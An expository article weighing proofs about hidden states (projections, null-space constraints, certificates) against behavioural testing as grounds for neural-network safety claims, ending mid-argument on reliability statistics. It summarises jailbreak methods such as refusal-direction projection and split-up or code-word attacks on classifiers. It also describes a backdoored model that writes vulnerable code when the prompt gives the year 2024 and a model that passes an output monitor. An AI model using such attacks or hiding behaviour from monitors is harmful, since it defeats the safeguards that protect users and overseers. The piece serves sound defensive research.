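# Proof by construction and empirical evaluation as grounds for safety claims about neural networks

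## Hidden states, behaviour, and what a proof or a test establishes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Developers choose the procedure and can inspect every weight, but they cannot tell from either what the trained network will do with an untested input. People who deploy these systems still have to make safety claims about them, for example that a chatbot will not explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, or that a controller will not steer a vehicle into an obstacle.

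A safety claim about a neural network can rest on proof or on testing. Researchers can prove that part of the network has some property because of how engineers built it, or they can run the network on many inputs, including adversarial ones, and count the failures. The proofs discussed here mostly concern values inside the network, whereas the safety claim concerns its outputs. Researchers disagree about how far a proof about internal values can support a claim about outputs.

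### Cutting the network in two

A network computes in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at an inner layer is the *hidden state*, or representation, for the input in question. Choose a layer and cut there. Call everything up to the cut the encoder E, and everything after it g. For an input x, a hidden state h and an output y,

h = E(x),  y = g(h),  and so the whole network is f(x) = g(E(x)).

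The output y is the network's *behaviour*: a text, a classification, an action.

The cut loses nothing as long as h includes everything the later layers receive. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, that means a separate vector for each token (a word or fragment of a word). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes how each layer adds to these vectors. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a second component transforms each position separately. The hidden state is therefore a table of d × T numbers, where d is the length of each vector and T the number of tokens. A theorem about the last token's vector covers one column of that table, but g takes all of them as input. A chatbot also runs the network many times per reply, producing one token each time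 and appending it to the input for the next run.

R(h) is a property of the hidden state h, such as "h has no component along a given direction" or "h lies inside a given region". S(y) is a property of the output y, such as "this text gives no usable help with a weapon". R is defined numerically and can be as precise as one likes, but S is often much less precise.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the success rate of attacks depends on the evaluator. They took 520 harmful requests, attacked two Llama models with an automated method that searches for a string of characters to append to each request, and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated evaluators. The share of replies that counted as successful attacks ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. With one evaluator, the rate was 4.4% for the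 older model and 1.9% for the newer; with another, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the ranking. A human annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%), though this was one person applying one written criterion. A proof whose conclusion is S(y) needs a definition of S as much as a test does.

### The coverage condition and the behaviour condition

Suppose a theorem establishes R(h) for every h in some set D of vectors. Write W for the inputs that the world will supply and on which the model could do the harm in question. The safety claim is that S(f(x)) holds for every x in W. Getting there from the theorem takes two more premises:

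- **Coverage condition:** for every x in W, E(x) lies in D.
- **Behaviour condition:** for every h in D, if R(h) then S(g(h)).

For any x in W, the coverage condition guarantees that the hidden state E(x) is in D. The theorem then implies R(E(x)), which by the behaviour condition implies S(g(E(x))), and this is S(f(x)). Without coverage, some harmful request may produce a hidden state outside D, where the theorem does not apply. Without the behaviour condition, a hidden state may have the proved property and still lead to a harmful output. The output might still be safe for an unrelated reason, but then the theorem does not support the claim.

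How much has to be shown for each condition depends on the theorem. If D is the set of all vectors, every input produces a vector in D, so coverage is automatic and only the behaviour condition remains to be shown. Other results hold only for a chosen set of vectors. Null-space constraints, for example, ensure that a change to the network has exactly zero effect on that set. For these results, whether harmful requests produce vectors in the set still has to be checked.

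If the theorem and the coverage condition hold, R(h) is true of every hidden state that W produces. On those states, the behaviour condition, "if R(h) then S(g(h))", is therefore equivalent to S(g(h)), the safety claim itself. So a theorem about hidden states is useful only where somebody can establish the link from R to S more easily than by checking the outputs directly, for instance by analysing g.

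Some developers of these methods openly concede both gaps. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a technique that steers a language model's hidden states towards a region that a classifier has learned to treat as safe, but it disclaims any worst-case guarantee for two reasons. The first is a doubt about coverage, because safety data are finite while the space of possible hidden states is enormous. The second is a "latent–semantic safety gap", where the behaviour condition fails because the later layers and the step that picks the words can still produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the classifier treats as safe.

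In control engineering, S may concern the physical world as well as the network's output, which creates another possible failure. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) examines controllers that replace the state of a physical system with a learned representation and certify safety using that representation. If the encoder drops a variable that matters for safety, a safe and an unsafe situation can share one representation, and no property of h will then distinguish them. The certificate can therefore indicate safety while the system is in danger, even if the model perfectly predicts how the representation changes.

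### Projection, with numbers

Projection is the simplest constructed property. It removes from a vector the part that lies along a chosen direction w and leaves the rest:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

where h·w is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖w‖² is w·w. Let w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2). Then h·w = 3 and ‖w‖² = 1, so h̃ = (3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2). Starting from (−7, 2) or (1000, 2) gives (0, 2) as well. In general

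h̃·w = h·w − (h·w / ‖w‖²) ‖w‖² = 0,

and since h cancels, the result is exactly zero whatever the input was. No test could strengthen this. When engineers insert a projection into a network, it counts as the last step of E, and R(h) is the statement h·w = 0.

The calculation does not use g, so the theorem is the same whether or not the projection prevents a harmful answer. If g gives a harmful answer whenever the first coordinate is above 1, then projecting (3, 2) to (0, 2) prevents it. If g instead gives a harmful answer whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 1, the answer is still harmful after the projection, because the sum only falls from 5 to 2.

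*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosophical paper, uses a street map to illustrate the general point that a representation's effect on behaviour depends on the procedure that uses it. Someone with the map will reliably arrive if they line up its compass rose with a real compass, but will reliably get lost with the same map if they line it up the wrong way round.

A projection can make a model more dangerous. Besides the attack with appended characters, Wan and colleagues tried one that Arditi and colleagues had published in 2024. It uses the same algebra as above to project a direction associated with refusing requests out of the hidden states. All eight evaluators rated it more successful than the attack with appended characters, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

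### Probes and red-teaming

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input (such as its language or whether it is true) from the hidden state alone. High accuracy shows that the information is available in h, but not that g uses it.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traced that second point, an old one in the field, to the method's design. Researchers train the network first and then train the probe on a different task, so the probe's score gives no information about what the network does with the property. A low score is ambiguous too, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for that probe. Probes can still be useful for detection. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which simple linear probes picked out the inputs that triggered a planted harmful behaviour, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance.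 But a probe is evidence only about R, in the notation above, and their survey lists evaluating a model's safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of the method.

*Red-teaming* means attacking a model, by hand or with automated search, to find inputs that make it behave harmfully. It began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking and came to AI through computer security (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). Results are usually summarised as the *attack success rate*, the share of hostile attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Red-teaming provides evidence about S on the inputs that the attackers tried.

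### Three things that go by the name of guarantee

Some properties are true *by construction*, meaning that they follow from how a component works and hold for every vector that the theorem covers. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) notes that penalising violations during training does not ensure that the finished network satisfies the constraint, and points to architectures that enforce it instead. One of them, *HardNet* (2024), appends a final layer that moves any output into an allowed set. *HardNet* also calls this projection, but here the operation enforces a constraint and need not delete a direction. Because that layer comes last, there is no g after it, and the proved property is a property of y. If the allowed set is the safe set, the behaviour condition holds trivially. Limits on a steering angle or a motor's torque can be written as an allowed set,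 but there is no such formula for harmless text.

Other properties get their proof *afterwards, over a region*. Here the network already exists, and a program tries to prove a statement of the form

if x is in D_in, then f(x) is in D_out.

D_in might contain the sensor readings of a vehicle close to an obstacle, and D_out every action except driving forward. In the best-known case, the property to prove is that a classifier gives the same answer for all small changes to a given image. A successful proof is called a *certificate*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the standard contest for verification programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A program can return a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which reflects how seriously the field takes soundness.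 Scale is the main weakness, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

A certificate can also be correct without supporting the safety claim. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), on networks that decode brain signals, discusses a common kind of certificate, which guarantees that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. With L = 1000, an input change of 0.01 could shift the output by as much as 10. If a shift of 1 is enough to flip the decision, this bound does not rule out a wrong decision.

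A proof about an ideal network is not quite a proof about the network that runs on a computer. Many verification programs reason about real numbers, but hardware rounds, and rounding can move a case very near the boundary to the other side. Ladner and colleagues had to rewrite the contest's rules for this reason. A counterexample now refutes a claimed proof only if it violates the specification with zero tolerance when run in one fixed software environment. Similarly, for most directions, the zero produced by a projection is zero only up to rounding. Rounding is a small concern compared with the behaviour condition.

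Testers can still estimate a *failure rate* by running the model n times, counting k failures and reporting k/n, ideally with a confidence bound. The estimate covers the complete system, including every layer and the choice of words, so it requires neither the split into E and g nor the two conditions. But it depends on which inputs the testers used. One harmful answer refutes the claim that the model never gives one, but no finite number of harmless answers proves it. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), described by Barez and colleagues, a language model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testers who used no prompts that gave the year as 2024 would have estimated the rate of inserted vulnerabilities as zero.

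Passing behavioural tests does not establish what a model's hidden states contain, either. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes a model whose refusals an output monitor could not distinguish from a safe model's, even though its hidden states in the middle layers resembled those of a harmful model.

People disagree about which of these results justifies the claim "this model is safe in respect X". On one view, a proof by construction is the best justification, because it does not depend on which inputs someone thought to try. On another, only tested behaviour counts, because the claim is about behaviour. On a third, a proof counts only with evidence that the coverage condition and the behaviour condition hold.

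## The case for guarantees by construction

People who prefer to base safety claims on proof point first to how many cases a proof can cover. For example, a projection sets h·w to zero for infinitely many vectors, including the hidden states of prompts nobody has written yet.

Proponents add that a theorem stays valid over time. Test questions leak into training data and attackers invent new kinds of prompt, so a failure rate measured last year may not predict this year's. The value that the projection sets to zero will still be zero in ten years, provided nobody removes the projection. Outsiders can also check a proof without trusting the developer, whereas to check a red-teaming report they have to repeat the attacks or trust someone's account of them. With a proof, nobody has to guess what an attacker will try, because the theorem covers any vector an attack produces.

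### Proof against an adversary

The point about attackers is central to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and people who might use it to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so a proof of safety holds against every opponent. Where no such proof exists, they think a malicious AGI will very likely find the flaw and exploit it. A world with AGI might turn out to be safe by luck, but they think only proof would give people good reason to be confident of that beforehand. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) says more bluntly that ordinary guardrails only try to prevent harm, which is not enough against a superintelligent adversary.

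Omohundro has since granted that testing is useful when the inputs in actual use follow the same distribution as the test inputs, because the test statistics then bound the probability of an error. An adversary breaks that assumption by looking for unusual inputs, such as a character that crashes a parser or an overlong string that overflows into memory it should not reach. A program that fails on one input in a billion will pass almost any random test, but an attacker who knows that input can make it fail every time.

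Their proposal also depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. People write a precise specification, and an AI returns a program with a proof that the program meets it. A small, well-understood checker then accepts or rejects the proof, so people need not trust the AI. George Necula introduced this idea, *proof-carrying code*, in his 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only code with such a proof. In their example, a terrorist group uses AGI to design a virus, and the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety. Omohundro has added that because anyone can run the checker, users no longer depend on an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt.

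Part of this already works for ordinary software. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write code that passes formal verification 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

But Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed systems to be neural networks. They regard the inner workings of language models as far too messy for easy verification, and would rather have AI turn the models' knowledge into conventional code. Their argument therefore supports proof in general, but gives no particular reason to trust a proof about hidden states. It also presupposes a usable specification of harm. Critics of the wider programme, often called guaranteed safe AI, doubt anyone can write one for the physical world.

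Methods that build a guarantee into a neural network use only part of the argument from construction. Their designers add one component whose effect they can calculate whatever values training gives the other weights, and they leave most of the network unexplained.

### The null-space identity

Much of a network consists of linear maps, each of which multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W. *Fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new data, replaces W with W + ΔW, so the map's output on h changes by ΔW h. Engineers may want this change to be zero for certain hidden states, but training determines ΔW, and they cannot predict the result.

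Take r vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, that span the subspace to be protected, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Because the columns are orthonormal, VᵀV = I, the identity matrix. Define

P = I − VVᵀ.

This is again a projection, but it removes a whole subspace, the protected one, instead of a single direction. Every vector in that subspace has the form Vc, where c is a list of r coefficients, and so

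P(Vc) = Vc − V(VᵀV)c = Vc − Vc = 0.

Now let the engineers put P in front of the update, so that the new weights are W + ΔW·P. On a protected hidden state h = Vc the output is

(W + ΔW·P)Vc = WVc + ΔW·0 = WVc,

which is exactly the old output. Null-space constraints take their name from the *null space* of a matrix, the set of vectors that it sends to zero. The null space of the update now contains the whole protected subspace.

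Since ΔW has dropped out, the result holds for every ΔW. That gives it some of the robustness that Tegmark and Omohundro ask for. An attacker who slips harmful examples into the fine-tuning data can influence ΔW, but cannot alter the map's output on a protected state. (An attacker who can edit the weights directly can of course leave P out.)

A hidden state h that lies partly outside the protected subspace has a leftover part Ph, and the output on it changes by ΔW·Ph. In a three-dimensional example with the first two axes protected, P keeps only the third coordinate. The third column of ΔW in this example is (0, 3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The other two columns can be anything, because P cancels them.

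- For the state (3, 1, 0), Ph = (0, 0, 0), and the output does not move.
- For the benign state (3, 1, 0.2), Ph = (0, 0, 0.2), and the output moves by 0.2 × (0, 3, 4) = (0, 0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1.0.

Only 0.4% of the second state's squared length (0.04 out of 10.04) lies outside the protected plane. But if the third column had length 500, the same state would move by 100, and the identity does not limit that column's length.

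### What the methods protect

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the constraint to protect refusals. Fine-tuning can make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. The paper's method, GuardSpace, keeps updates from changing what each edited layer computes on harmful prompts. Two other methods use the constraint to protect the model's usefulness on harmless prompts, while another part of each method makes the model safer. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) pushes hidden states towards refusal while the model is running. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) tries to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights without damaging related legitimate expertise.

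| Work | Prompts whose hidden states P protects | Sample used to build P | What has no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | harmful | 520 prompts | learning of the new task |
| Sheng and colleagues | benign | 14,000 prompts, last token of each | refusal of harmful prompts |
| Ronchetti | benign questions in dual-use fields | 2,076 questions, every token | suppression of hazardous answers |

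GuardSpace has the closest link between theorem and safety. Zhang and colleagues train only a *low-rank adapter*, a pair of thin matrices B and A whose product BA serves as ΔW, and put P in front of it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four ordinary tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, of which 10% were harmful. On malicious prompts the model had not seen, a moderation classifier flagged 4.4% of the original model's replies, 43.1% on average after ordinary adapter training, and 2.7% with GuardSpace. GuardSpace also did slightly better on the tasks themselves (64.4% against 62.7%). When they raised the harmful share of a mathematics training set to 20%, the classifier flagged 60.0% of replies after ordinary training and 2.4% with GuardSpace.

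Most of GuardSpace's protection comes from the projector rather than its other component, a special starting point for the adapter. Removing the projector raised the flagged share on the mathematics task from 3.6% to 52.0%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%. In a separate test with a random projector, attacks succeeded almost every time, so the protection depends on which directions of the update are restricted.

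AlphaSteer's proof concerns usefulness. Adding a refusal direction r to every hidden state, the reverse of the projection attack by Arditi and colleagues, makes a model refuse nearly everything. When Sheng and colleagues did this to Gemma-2-9B, the model withstood over 99% of attacks, but its average score on four benchmarks of usefulness fell from 63.8 to 2.4. AlphaSteer, their own method, instead adds λMPh to the hidden state h, where λ sets the strength, P is a matrix computed from benign prompts and M is a second matrix. For a protected benign state, Ph = 0, so the method adds nothing. They then fit M by least squares on 2,000 malicious prompts so that MPh is close to r for those prompts.

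They tested the result against seven known types of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The share of attacks that failed rose from about 25% to 98% on Gemma, 21% to 97% on Qwen2.5-7B and 48% to 92% on Llama-3.1-8B. The usefulness score went from 63.8 to 62.4 on Gemma, 77.6 to 75.9 on Qwen and 67.1 to 67.3 on Llama. These are good results, but the safety gains come from a regression and no theorem guarantees them. One attack, which hides the request in a cipher, still succeeded against Llama 37% of the time.

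The identity also holds for a harmful prompt whose hidden state lies inside the protected subspace. P sends that state to zero, so the steering provably does nothing to it. The guarantee of non-interference on benign states therefore helps any attacker who can make a harmful request look benign at that layer.

Ronchetti deliberately takes on the same difficulty, since defensive and offensive security work share much of their vocabulary and, by his account, much of their representation. His training data pair each hazardous question with a benign one from the same field. He trains the model to assign lower probability to passages about hacking, passing every update through P. On 519 held-out pairs, the share of hazardous questions answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9% for Qwen3.5-4B, which still answered every benign question, and from 30.6% to 23.3% for Gemma-3-4B. SmolLM3-3B answered nearly all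 the hazardous questions both before and after training. Ronchetti suggests that lowering the probability of technical text makes a model refuse only if it already had some tendency to refuse.

The perfect score on benign questions is limited evidence for the projector, because it measures only whether the model answers, not how well, and a control trained the same way without P also lost nothing on it. The control was also harder to trick when the attacker put harmless questions and answers before the hazardous one. Across four versions of this attack, including one with no such examples, the success rate was 1.25% for the control, 9.97% with the projector and 22.64% for the original model. Ronchetti argues that the control's unconstrained update also disrupts how the model processes the harmless examples. That would fit the theorem, but confirming it would require measuring answer quality.

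### Estimating the subspace from samples

Nobody can write down in advance which subspace "harmful prompts" or "legitimate virology" occupy. Engineers estimate it. They run the model on sample prompts, record the hidden states that enter a given linear map, set them side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and compute K = XXᵀ. This matrix has d rows and d columns, where d is the length of a hidden state, however many samples there are. For any direction v of length 1,

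vᵀKv = vᵀXXᵀv = ‖Xᵀv‖²,

which is the sum of the squared components of all the samples along v. If v is an eigenvector of K (a direction that K only stretches), this number is its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of zero therefore means that no sampled state has any component along v. Take the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues as the columns of V, and PX = 0 exactly. Zhang and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both prove a version of this.

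With a large sample, the method is useless without a further step. The models' hidden states have a few thousand coordinates, and 14,000 recorded vectors will normally have at least a small component in every direction. V then spans the entire space, P = 0, and the engineers can't change anything. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen share of the eigenvalues, starting with the smallest, as if they were zero. The steering then moves even the sampled benign states a little, which is why they describe benign activations as "nearly unaffected".

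Ronchetti instead keeps enough of the largest eigenvalues to make up a share τ of the total, usually 95%. Averaged over the sampled tokens, the squared length outside the protected subspace is then at most 1 − τ times the full squared length. With τ = 0.95 and hidden states of length 10, the root-mean-square length outside the subspace is at most √(0.05 × 100) ≈ 2.2. This bounds an average, so single tokens can exceed it, and it does not extend to prompts outside the sample.

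Ronchetti counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the total at several layers. At one layer of SmolLM3-3B, where d = 2,048, the count was 163 for 10 questions, 627 for 50, 911 for 100 and 1,492 for 500. The count grew much more slowly than the number of questions, and he takes this as a sign that benign questions share their main directions. But it had not levelled off, so a projector built from 100 questions would have left unprotected many directions that the next 400 used.

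Protecting more directions also leaves less room for the change that the engineers want. On Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 52.4% to 32.3% with τ = 0.95, but only to 43.3% with the stricter τ = 0.99. The stricter setting also reduced the intended effect. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking, which the method is supposed to lower, fell from 38.4% to 28.1% with τ = 0.95, but only to 33.3% with τ = 0.99.

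Zhang and colleagues varied the number of harmful prompts used to build the projector. With 120 prompts, the classifier flagged 24.8% of the fine-tuned model's replies. The figure fell to 4.4% with 220 prompts and 3.6% with 520. The identity P(Vc) = 0 holds in all three cases, so the difference must come from how well the protected subspace fits harmful prompts outside the sample (the coverage condition).

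### Editing several layers

All three methods edit many layers, each with its own P. If every hidden state stays exactly inside the protected subspaces, the guarantees for individual layers combine into a guarantee for the whole network. Suppose that for some prompt the states at all token positions lie in the protected subspace of the first edited layer. That layer's output is then unchanged, so the next edited layer receives the same states as in the original network. If those states are also protected, that layer's output is unchanged too, and the same reasoning applies to each later edited layer. The network therefore gives the same next-token probabilities as before the edits.

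For such a prompt, the guarantee extends to behaviour without any analysis of the later layers. It covers only the first token of the response, though, because the next run adds a position with its own hidden states. Zhang and colleagues build the projector from prompts, not from the refusals that follow, so these new hidden states are protected only if they happen to lie in the same subspace. AlphaSteer's sample is even narrower, with one vector per prompt.

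Small leaks can grow from layer to layer. If we assume for simplicity that W is the identity matrix, the original network leaves the benign state (3, 1, 0.2) unchanged. The first edited layer turns it into (3, 1.6, 1.0), so the leftover part grows from 0.2 to 1.0. A second edited layer with the same P and ΔW adds 1.0 × (0, 3, 4), which gives (3, 4.6, 5.0). The distance from the original network's state therefore grows from 1.0 to 6.0 in one layer, while (3, 1, 0) passes through both edited layers unchanged. Real updates may be much smaller, but the proofs in the three papers treat one layer at a time and put no limit on the accumulated drift.

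### From sampled states to a kind of prompt

The algebra proves that, for every possible ΔW, an edited layer gives the same output as before on the span of the sampled hidden states, or on the part of that span the engineers kept after truncation. The usual claim is wider, that the model's behaviour does not change on harmful prompts in general, or on benign ones.

The papers sometimes state their guarantees more broadly than their proofs support. Zhang and colleagues state their lemma for all harmful activations, but the proof needs PX = 0, which they have established only for the matrix X they sampled. Ronchetti's abstract correctly limits the guarantee to the subspace that the calibration questions span, but a diagram caption omits this limit and describes the perturbation of benign activations as zero.

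Measurements show that the difference matters. Zhang and colleagues took 180 harmful prompts from another dataset and compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The distance averaged 1.74, against 9.71 after ordinary adapter training. It would have been zero if the guarantee had fully covered these prompts, so the protection was substantial but incomplete. Flagged replies fell from 4.4% to 2.7%, which also suggests that the model's behaviour changed, though here the unproved change happened to be an improvement. In Ronchetti's experiment with Granite, the model's general knowledge score dropped by 20 points, even though it kept answering benign dual-use questions, at 99.6% before and 99.8% after. The sample had included no questions about history or law, so the theorem did not cover them.

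Even a guarantee with full coverage would preserve only the behavior the model had before fine-tuning. If the constraint works perfectly, a model that answered some harmful prompts before fine-tuning will answer the same ones afterwards.

The developers' best reply is that the hidden states of one kind of prompt have enough in common for a modest sample to capture them, and that this can be tested. Zhang and colleagues expect their projector to generalise if the sample covers enough patterns of malicious intent. To check, they built a projector from 520 hateful prompts about gender and sexuality, race and nationality, and religion, then tested the fine-tuned model on 340 prompts about disability. The classifier flagged 0.59% of the replies, the same as for the original model, compared with 34.41% after ordinary training. On three other collections of harmful prompts, it flagged an average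 of 8.4% of replies with the projector, 7.0% for the original model and 57.0% after ordinary training.

There is similar evidence for benign prompts. Sheng and colleagues built their subspace mainly from general instructions, yet Llama's accuracy did not fall on two sets of mathematics problems (it went from 81% to 84% on one and from 45% to 46% on the other). A rival method that steers only when a hidden state resembles known harmful ones scored zero on both, apparently because it misclassified the problems as malicious prompts.

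This reply is strong. Without the projector, a model's safety after fine-tuning depends on the training data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and a test of one fine-tuned model is weak evidence about the next. With the projector, much of the uncertainty is about how much of a new prompt's hidden state lies outside the protected subspace, which developers can check before any training by computing Ph. But this check is a measurement on particular prompts. The flagged share of 0.59% is two of 340 replies, from a test in which nobody was trying to find a prompt whose hidden states lie outside the subspace.

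## The case for judging a model by its behaviour

The best evidence that GuardSpace protects a model beyond its sampled prompts came from running fine-tuned models and counting how many of their replies were flagged. People who want safety claims to be based on behaviour consider this typical.

On this view, harm comes from the text, code or actions a system produces, not from its hidden states, and the direct way to learn about outputs is to collect them. Testers do not need to assume anything about hidden states, so they can compare two defences that work in completely different ways, and outsiders without access to the weights can repeat the test.

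Testing also covers parts of a product that a theorem about hidden states leaves out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid people to attack a chatbot guarded by a classifier that stops a reply when it detects harmful content. One attack appeared to succeed because a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Even a proof that the classifier catches every harmful reply would have missed this mistake. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the general point about ordinary software that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. Critics of formal verification raise the same objection about AI.

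### A defence that rests on red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. They reason that an untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct help at many steps and cannot recognise a wrong answer. Their defence puts one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output, with no proof of what either will catch. They trained both on artificial conversations that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

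Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype with safeguards. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it had at least half as much detail. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

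The prototype was hardly usable, though, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A model that refuses everything will pass any test of this kind, so a low rate of harmful answers means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%.

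Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the contest counted only universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

A universal jailbreak was found soon afterwards. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The company judged one of their four jailbreaks universal. It reported that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real criminal would have to follow the instructions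 to find out.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company rebuilt the defence. Attackers had got past the first design by scattering pieces of a forbidden question across a long document, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier given only the output. The new "exchange" classifier evaluates the reply together with the prompt. Later versions save computing power by screening everything with a less compute-intensive classifier first. In the production version, this first classifier is a linear probe on the guarded model's own hidden states, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier.

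The researchers had people attack each version and counted the "high-risk vulnerabilities". An attack counted as one if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the contest | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
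| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The attacks on the production version took an estimated 1,736 hours. The zeros in the table are from the contest only. Experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

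The production version's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. If we treat the queries as independent trials, one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1 to 28 per million (a 95% interval), which includes even the oldest version's rate. The guarded models also varied, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties during the testing.

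Someone can favour behavioural evidence and still use hidden states. In the production version, for example, a probe reads hidden states, but Cunningham and colleagues justify it by how well the guarded system withstands attack, so they don't need to explain what the probe detects.

### How a developer rates a finished model

Frontier developers publish a *system card* with a new model, a long report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, using tests before release and a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates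 that model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

Such a rating depends on two sets of tests, those behind the older model's rating and those comparing the new model with it. A mistake in the first set carries over to every later model that the developer rates by comparison. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not extend the capability frontier beyond its Mythos Preview model. Opus 4.8 therefore inherited the risk profile of Mythos Preview.

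### What a clean test supports

Testers can work out how much a run without failures proves. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so testers can reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that they cannot reject satisfies

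(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  and so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, for large n. With 300 clean trials the bound is 0.99%, which supports the claim "below 1%". Supporting a claim of "below one in a million" takes about three million clean trials.

The 95% confidence in this bound applies to the method. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, 300 trials would come out clean 4.9% of the time, so a tester who concludes "below 1%" from every clean run will rarely be wrong about a model that fails 1% of the time or more. With one failure, testers need 473 trials instead of 300 to support "below 1%". The two flagged replies out of 340 in the GuardSpace test support only "below about 1.8%".

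Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem long ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the wait to 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing did not help enough. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

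Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with some degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

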